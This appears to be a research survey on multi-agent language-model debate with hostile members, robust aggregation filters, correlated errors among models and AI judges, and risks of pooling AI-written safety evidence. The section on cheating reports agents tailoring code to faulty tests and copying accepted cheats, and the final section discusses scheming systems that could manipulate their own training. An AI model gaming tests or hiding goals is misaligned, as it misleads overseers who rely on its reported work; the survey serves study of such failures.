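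## Experiments with groups of models that include faulty members

The members of a reward-model ensemble score each reply without seeing one another's scores. In group discussion, by contrast, several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, revise their own over a few rounds, and then vote. Papers often call this multi-agent debate, although no model has to defend an assigned side and there is no separate judge. During the discussion, one member's error can spread to the others before they vote.

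Suppose five models choose between two answers. Four are honest, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The fifth is faulty and always argues for the wrong answer. If they vote without talking, the group is right when at least three of the honest models are right, which happens 82% of the time.

Now suppose the members read each other's answers first, and each honest member that was right has a 10% chance of being misled. If no wrong member corrects its answer, the group is right 69% of the time. If each wrong member has a 60% chance of correcting its answer, the group is right 88% of the time. Discussion leaves accuracy unchanged when it corrects 40% of the wrong members, because right members outnumber wrong ones four to one.

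### Discussion among honest models

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with discussion using five copies of a small model, none of them faulty, on seven sets of questions covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, a vote without discussion 76.9%, and the best form of discussion 73.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

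In a simple model, reading one another's answers does not change the members' accuracy on average. Each member keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds one for each answer it reads. Suppose every member starts with 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, so that it answers correctly 70% of the time. Reading five such answers adds an average of 3.5 to the right answer's tally and 1.5 to the wrong one's. The right answer then has 10.5 out of 15, which is still 70%. Chance moves some groups towards the truth and others away from it, but the average across groups stays the same. The proof treats each answer as only a vote, so it does not cover cases where a member follows an argument and sees that it is correct.

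This possibility matters more for logic puzzles, where a reader can check each step. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of three models puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. The teams had to work out who was which, discussing one character at a time. With four characters, the team's majority verdict was fully correct on 17% of puzzles before discussion and 69% afterwards. With eight characters, the share rose from 3% to 36%. A stronger model broke ties, which may have raised the teams' scores, but the individual members also became much more accurate.

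Members still tended to follow the majority. Those that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. When they started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash members corrected themselves 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini members 30.0%, and members running the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 3.6%. Reversals of a wrong majority were rare, but they raised the final score more than any other change of mind. Teams with no clear majority at the start did better than otherwise similar teams, perhaps because their members had no majority to defer to.

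### One hostile member out of three

A faulty member can exploit this tendency to give way. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had panels of three models discuss difficult mathematics problems for five rounds. In some panels, they prompted one member to argue confidently for a wrong answer. The table shows the results of replacing one of three copies of Llama-3.1-70B with gpt-oss-120b. The middle columns cover the first revision, after the members had read each other's answers once.

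| Panel | How often honest members changed their answer | Share of changes that ended in a wrong answer | Final accuracy of honest members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Llama | 12% | 89% | 42% |
| Two copies of Llama and an honest gpt-oss | 42% | 35% | 71% |
| Two copies of Llama and a hostile gpt-oss | 44% | 90% | 22% |

Honest members moved to a wrong answer on about 40% of occasions when the hostile member was present, compared with 11% with three copies of Llama. The difference arose because they changed their answers far more often with the hostile member present. The share of changes that ended in a wrong answer was almost the same in both cases.

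Nilayam and colleagues' advice on whether to add an outside model that might be hostile depends on how the outcome is measured. On the share of changes that end badly, an honest outsider improves the result by 54 points and a hostile one worsens it by 1, so adding an outsider is worthwhile unless it is at least 98% likely to be hostile. On final accuracy, an honest outsider adds 29 points and a hostile one subtracts 20, which lowers the limit to about 59%.

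An honest outsider also helped when one of the copies of Llama was hostile. For problems that every honest member had got right at first, the team counted how often at least one honest member ended up wrong. This happened on 13.6% of the problems with no hostile member and 30.8% with a hostile Llama. The rate fell to 6.1% when an honest gpt-oss replaced one of the two honest copies of Llama. GPT-4.1 panels showed a smaller benefit, with rates of 8.7%, 9.1% and 5.4% in the same order. Some of the benefit probably comes from ability rather than diversity, because gpt-oss is likely better at math and counted as one of the honest members. A cleaner test would use an outsider no better at math than the models it joins.

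### Filters from the classical theory

Unlike honest members of a classical protocol, prompted models don't all follow a fixed rule, and they often fail to agree even when nothing is at stake. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 honest models to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. For the larger of the two models tested, merely mentioning that saboteurs might be present lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the team added one to four hostile members to eight honest ones, the groups succeeded even less often. They mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a bad number.

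Discarding extreme proposals can help a group of models agree despite hostile members. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had 15 honest copies of a small model try to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, while hostile members pushed for very high or very low numbers. The classical requirement of at least 3f + 1 members, where f is the number of hostile ones, allows up to seven hostile members alongside 15 honest ones. Without any filtering of proposals, the groups often failed with only two hostile members. When each honest member first discarded the most extreme proposals, as in the classical algorithm for approximate agreement, the groups agreed in nearly every run, even with more than seven hostile members.

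The classical limit applies to the worst possible opponent, but these opponents were much weaker. Each sent everyone the same number, nearly always an extreme one, and the filter removes extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas note that proposals within the range of the honest members' proposals could evade the filter.

Answers in words can't be ranked from highest to lowest, so a filter needs a score. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, used each member's confidence. Members adopt answers from more confident neighbours, and the group picks the answer with the highest average confidence. They report correct group answers with six faulty members out of seven, although the classical limit is two. But the faulty members were weaker models trying to answer correctly, and each task had only ten questions, which the team had chosen because strong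 models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. In the most successful version, the confidence came from a classifier trained to recognise correct answers from a model's internal activity, so the group only had to follow the member that the classifier scored highest.

A hostile member can claim to be certain. Lee and colleagues tested their filter, in which each member scores its neighbours' answers itself, against this tactic. Four copies of GPT-5 and two of GPT-4o answered commonsense questions with one hostile member that always reported full confidence. With confidence weighting, the accuracy of the GPT-5 members fell from about 84% to between 17% and 39%, depending on which members could communicate with each other. With the filter, their accuracy ended between 78% and 82%.

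In another test, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol faced three hostile members on competition mathematics. Before any discussion, all four were right on every problem. Afterwards, they were right 10% of the time with confidence weighting and 93% with the filter. A plain vote at the start would have been right every time, by four votes to three.

In Jo and Park's system, some models write answers and others score them on five criteria, with no discussion between them. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' score lists. Jo and Park tested one question with eight honest evaluators and a growing number of hostile ones, which gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the rest. The system chose an honest answer with up to six hostile evaluators, but chose the bad one with seven.

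Seven faulty evaluators out of fifteen are still a minority, but they can shift a median enough to change the winner. The honest evaluators also disagreed widely, with scores for one answer ranging from 17 to 94 out of 100. The best honest answer would still have won under an ordinary median of the total scores, by 66 points to 39, so combining the five criteria in this way may have made the system slightly less robust.

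Comparing explanations is another option. Xu, Ounis and colleagues tried filtering explanations by their meaning, but this caught at most 8% of those with corrupted reasoning. A simpler comparison of wording caught between 38% and 80%. Both methods wrongly flagged 5% of the honest explanations.

In the table below, the classical limit is the 3f + 1 bound, except in the last row, where it is the limit for a median.

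| System | Result | Classical limit | What the faulty members did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing extreme numbers (Anand and Pappas) | Survived more than 7, with 15 honest members | 7 | Pushed for extreme numbers |
| Confidence weighting (Zheng and colleagues) | Survived 6 of 7 | 2 | Made honest mistakes |
| Confidence weighting, tested by Lee and colleagues | Failed with 1 hostile member of 7 | 2 | Gave wrong answers with full confidence |
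| Members score each other (Lee and colleagues) | Survived 3 of 7 | 2 | Gave wrong answers with full confidence |
| Geometric median (Jo and Park) | Survived 6 of 14, failed with 7 of 15 | 6 of 14, 7 of 15 | Gave full marks or zero |

Several systems beat the classical limit because the researchers had scripted or prompted the faulty members, which did not adapt to the filter. Most tasks also had answers that a capable model could check. A computer in a classical protocol can't tell a false vote from a true one, but a strong model can redo a mathematics problem and ignore six wrong answers. When the model can't check the answer, the classical limit is a safer guide. The failures are more informative than the successes, because a more capable opponent could do at least as much damage as a scripted one.

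### When honest members start to cheat

All these limits assume that the number of faulty members is fixed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when honest members can see a teammate cheat. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents in total. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests contained a mistake, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told to report a task they couldn't complete as specified and not to tailor their code to the tests. Those that tailored their code anyway counted as cheating.

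Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier programs. After seeing a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Suppose a developer measures the 7% cheating rate and builds a seven-member voting protocol that tolerates two faults. If the members cheat independently, the protocol fails about 1% of the time. But if they have all seen one cheat accepted, nearly all of them will cheat, and the protocol will almost always fail. The developer's estimate was accurate for members working alone, but it doesn't apply once they can read each other's work.

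The "accepted" label came from an automatic check that approved any program that passed the visible tests. Explaining this rule led more agents to cheat, even when they had nothing to copy. Of the 68 agents that read the explanation, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that did not read it. The check was supposed to separate good work from bad, but it also gave agents the impression that cheating was allowed.

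Rejecting a cheat only partly kept other agents from copying it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the faulty test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

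Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if the cheat had not yet been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of these agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%).

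Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. In each network, one agent always cheated, 64 always submitted honest work, and the other 191 could choose. On one programming problem, 11% of the free agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30%, or about 57 per network, did so three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

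Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, work out when cheating should grow. Suppose agents work in a chain, and each reads k programs that passed the tests in the previous round. If a small share x of those programs are cheats, an agent sees one with a probability of about kx. It then produces a working cheat of its own with probability c. Agents that see no cheats pass the tests with probability u. The share of cheats among the next round's passing programs is therefore about

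x × kc/u.

Cheating spreads if the factor kc/u is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With k = 5 and c = 10%, the factor is about 0.6 when honest agents pass 80% of the time, but 2 when they pass only 25% of the time. Cheating spreads more easily on hard tasks because there are fewer honest solutions to copy. The factor doesn't depend on x, so starting with few cheats delays the spread but doesn't prevent it.

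The first cheats came from small models that had learned to fool the tests during reinforcement learning. On hard tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro agents cheated more and more along the chain after the original cheater had left. The comments justifying the cheat in the copied programs also became more persuasive.

Models differed greatly in how readily they copied cheats, and the two studies give different impressions of the same developers. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of cheat in 85% of its programs after reading ten examples from Hu and colleagues, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. Even GPT-5.5 cheated in up to 29.5% of cases when it could revise a program that had failed the tests. The studies used different models and cheats, so neither supports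 a general ranking of developers.

In most of Vaid's experiments, the first cheat was planted, and every task was a programming problem on which an honest agent couldn't pass all the tests. The experiments are strong evidence that seeing a cheat can cause more cheating under those conditions, but they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

Hu and colleagues also tested ways to stop cheats from reaching the final result. When one model combined four members' programs into a final version, cheats almost never survived if an honest member's program had also passed the tests, but some survived if no honest program had passed. Separate models that reviewed each program blocked most cheats. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that a program had passed the tests, and the strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

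## Measurements of shared errors across language models

Software engineers faced the problem of shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program independently, and the system uses the majority output. If each program fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, a given pair fails together once in a million cases.

### Independently written programs

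*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, which differed between programs so that the screening wouldn't remove shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases.

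If the programs fail independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the probability that none of them fails on a given case is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). Subtracting this and the probability that exactly one fails from 1 gives the probability that at least two fail on the same case. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that, if failures were independent, this should have happened in 127 of the million cases. It happened in 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more. Eight programs failed at once in two of the cases.

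Copying among classmates alone can't explain the shared faults, because they always involved programs from both universities. One program from Virginia failed in 323 cases, and one from California failed in all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would most likely never have failed together.

Some of the shared faults came from common misconceptions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked whether three points lie on a line but missed one of the two arrangements in which they do. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused these faults.

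Knight and Leveson concluded only that a vote among programs may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Some supporters of N-version programming still objected, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the experiment in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents wrote 69 programs from the same specification, and 48 passed the acceptance test. The table gives the joint failures in a million cases, as Shape of Code reports them.

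| Programs | Number that passed | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 27 | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 13 | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 18 | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 17 | 6 | 424 |

The observed numbers for the three languages are almost identical. This suggests that the agents failed on much the same cases in every language, although the totals alone can't prove it.

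### Nine judges with about two effective votes

Kohli also measured shared errors in a panel of nine language models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%.

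With independent errors, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli calculated this as follows:

1. Sort the sentence pairs into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed about them.
2. For each judge and each group, count how often the judge gives each label when a certain label is correct. One judge might answer "contradiction" for 20% of the hard pairs whose correct label is "neither".
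3. For each sentence pair, draw a random vote for each judge with these frequencies, independently of the other judges, and take the majority. Repeat this 10,000 times.

The result is higher than the 87% accuracy of a majority vote among nine independent judges who are each right 68% of the time on two-option questions, because with three labels the wrong votes can split between the two wrong labels.

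The real judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the usual formula the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They all chose the same label for 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% for the panel on the other pairs. Unanimity was therefore still a sign of accuracy, but a unanimous panel was wrong about once in 11 cases, while one with independent errors would be wrong about once in 5,000.

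The judges may have made the same errors because they found the same questions hard. The simulation allows for this by treating groups of sentence pairs separately, which accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy with three groups and 13.5% with ten. However, the groups reflect what people find hard, so they could miss questions that are easy for people but hard for every model. Errors on those questions would make the panel less reliable for a developer, even if they were attributed to difficulty.

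Kohli also used a permutation test to check whether chance and shared difficulty could produce a correlation as high as 0.39. Within each difficulty group, the test shuffles each judge's right and wrong answers separately across the questions. This keeps each judge's number of errors the same but removes any tendency to err on the same questions as the others. For example, if two judges were both wrong on the same three questions out of ten, their errors would match completely in only 1 of 120 shuffles on average. Across 10,000 shuffles of the real data, the average correlation was 0.06, and none came close to 0.39.

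Ambiguous sentences could explain some of the shared errors, because a model that disagrees with most annotators isn't always wrong. But the judges also shared errors on a second task, where they chose the better of two replies and the correct choice was fixed in advance. The panel was right 92.7% of the time but still had only 2.0 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step about the sentences gave slightly worse results, with 1.9 effective votes and 69.2% accuracy.

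### Which models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It left out other questions because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four answer options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

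They then estimated how much different features contribute to agreement on wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and a shared architecture by about 8. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more often than two average models. On the smaller leaderboard, that difference was 13.5 points, while a shared developer added only 2. Someone who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get a panel whose members give the same wrong answers more often than mediocre models would.

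Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models of comparable accuracy from other developers. To measure similarity, the paper takes the rate at which two models agree, subtracts the rate expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest possible difference. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81.3% of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 90%, the score is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

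Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Question difficulty therefore probably explains little of the trend toward similar errors in more accurate models, even if those models miss only the hardest questions, where the same wrong answer is especially likely. The trend was stronger in models with further training to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that switching to a different kind of architecture may not be enough to restore diversity.

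Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-form answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for how accurate those models were. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

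Kim and colleagues explain how this can happen even when a judge has no bias toward its own model family. If the judge would make a particular mistake, it marks that mistake as correct and the right answer as wrong. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself and underrates stronger ones.

Goel and colleagues also studied strong models trained on a weaker model's labels. The strong model usually improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. After accounting for the gap in accuracy, the correlation between similarity of mistakes and improvement weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 but remained negative. This doesn't prove that similarity reduces the benefit, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing what it can do.

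### How often every model fails at once

All of these studies compare models in pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that pairwise comparisons can't establish how often a whole panel fails together. This all-fail rate limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the members' answers. If the members are all wrong on the same 5% of questions, no vote among them can be right on more than 95%.

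Chen's proof uses two panels of three models. The table adapts it to four questions that come up equally often.

| Question | Wrong in panel A | Wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | Models 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Models 1 and 2 | Model 1 |
| 3 | Models 1 and 3 | Model 2 |
| 4 | Models 2 and 3 | Model 3 |

In both panels, each model is wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair is wrong together on one. That joint error rate of one quarter is the product of the two models' individual error rates of one half, so every pair has a correlation of zero. Yet all the models in panel B are wrong together on one of the four questions, which never happens in panel A.

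The formula for effective votes gives three for both panels because it uses only the correlation between pairs. But a majority vote is right 25% of the time in panel A and 75% of the time in panel B. Panel B does better under majority voting, even though all its members are sometimes wrong together, because its other errors are spread thinly across questions. Someone who could always pick the right member would prefer panel A, where at least one member is right on every question. A developer therefore needs to measure the whole panel's performance under the rule the developer will use.

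Chen tested up to 67 models from 21 developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Task | Models | Questions | Missed by every model | All-fail rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (below 3%) |
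| Science, written answers | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

The last two rows come from the same set of science questions. Offering answer options makes it rare for all the models to fail, partly because some guess correctly. If 18 models all guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right more than 99% of the time. Lucky guesses don't help a panel much, because nobody can tell which answers they are.

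These rates are based on few failures and depend on the grading. Five language models graded the written science answers by majority vote. The all-fail rate fell to 3.8% when one grader's approval was enough and rose to 24.1% when all five had to approve. A mistake in an answer key would also look like a failure by every model. For the programming problems, Chen guarded against this by keeping only those whose published solution passed the tests.

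Chen tested whether the correlation between pairs could explain the results in mathematics by fitting a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model, in which each pair of language models errs together about as often as observed. The copula predicted that all 67 language models would fail on 2.3% of the MATH-500 problems, less than half the observed rate. A simpler version was accurate for pairs but increasingly underestimated the all-fail rate as the pool grew, by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67.

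Chen's explanation is that there are some problems that every model gets wrong. Suppose these make up 5% of problems, and each model fails independently on 20% of the rest. Two models then both fail on 8.8% of problems. As more models are added, the share of problems that all of them fail falls towards 5% but never below it, whereas in the fitted model it keeps falling towards zero.

The size of the gap also depends on the measure of correlation. With the ordinary correlation between the models' records of right and wrong answers, the simpler version predicts a rate of only 0.16%, which makes the observed rate look 32 times too high. Chen mistakenly used this correlation in an earlier version of the analysis.

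### What reduces shared errors

Using models from different developers, the most obvious remedy, has helped surprisingly little. In Kohli's panel, errors had an average correlation of 0.44 between models of the same family and 0.39 between models of different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9, partly because the panel shrank to seven judges and partly because the best judges tended to miss the same questions.

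Diversity helps more when the members are about equally good. Chen compared three votes from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the single best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 in the diverse group and 0.80 in the repeated answers, or about 1.6 and 1.2 effective votes. The diverse group averaged 2.7 percentage points higher accuracy. But when Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models of unequal ability, the majority vote on a hard set of questions was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one.

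More complex ways of combining the votes didn't solve the problem either. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and, separately, using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes without knowing the answers. Across four sets of questions, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the accuracy independent judges would reach. Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain vote on the main set. When judges share errors, a judge can look reliable because it agrees with the others, even if all of them are wrong.

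Some methods try to model the correlations directly. One that gave less weight to judges with overlapping errors closed 21% of the gap on one set of questions, but did worse than a plain vote on another. Kohli also cites CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues that estimates hidden common causes of the judges' errors. CARE reduced errors in the combined result by up to 25%. Kohli didn't test it in the comparison, but expects it to face the same limit. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all judges share, so methods like CARE have to make assumptions about the common causes.

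Outside evidence can reveal such errors if it comes from a different kind of source, such as a program that checks answers exactly. Kim and colleagues recommend using known correct answers to measure the error separately for each pairing of a judge and the model it grades. These measurements still take a lot of human work. Kohli reports a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that needs 1,000 labels without an AI judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge.

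People also make shared errors, though apparently fewer than the models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison is somewhat biased in people's favor, because the annotators' own majority defined the correct answer.

### Adding up AI-produced safety evidence

Shared errors would be particularly dangerous in research on whether AI systems are safe. Some researchers hope that AI agents will do much of the work of aligning their more capable successors. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that relying on agents this way could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

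Someone eventually has to combine all the research into one estimate of how likely it is that the next system is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that it isn't. If the papers are independent, scheming is very unlikely given all ten. But they might all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory could be wrong.

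Suppose the prior probability that a system is scheming is 50%, and ten papers each report an experiment that always comes out well if the system is safe and comes out well half the time if it is scheming. If all ten come out well and the experiments are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose the experiments all rely on the same theory, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case every experiment comes out well whether or not the system is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would barely change it. All ten papers may have reported their results correctly, and the only mistake would be combining those results as if they were independent.

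Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for AI agents than for human researchers. Copies of one agent share weights and training data, and agents trained with the same reward model inherit its biases. Agents can also produce far more papers than human researchers, which makes it harder for people to notice what the papers have in common. Human reviewers may not catch the errors, since training on human approval tends to leave the ones that reviewers miss.

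Comparing papers two at a time could miss dependence among their results. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of results can depend on each other even when no two are correlated, as in Chen's panels. The correlations can also change suddenly. For example, many papers might assume that a system can't manipulate its own training, and their conclusions could all fail at once if a more capable system learns to do so.

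In most sciences, later experiments would eventually correct such a mistake. Here, developers might release the system before anyone noticed, and the harm could be irreversible.

The argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured how strongly the errors in AI-written safety research are correlated. The measurements above come mostly from short questions with known answers. Agents doing research have more room to take different approaches, but their work also involves more assumptions that they could share.

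Bowkis and colleagues suggest using a method from safety engineering to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, though the map can include only the dependencies that someone has thought of. Relying on a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but then someone has to trust the agent that selects them. They also propose having agents forecast sets of related events, then comparing the forecasts with the outcomes to test whether the agents accounted for the correlations.
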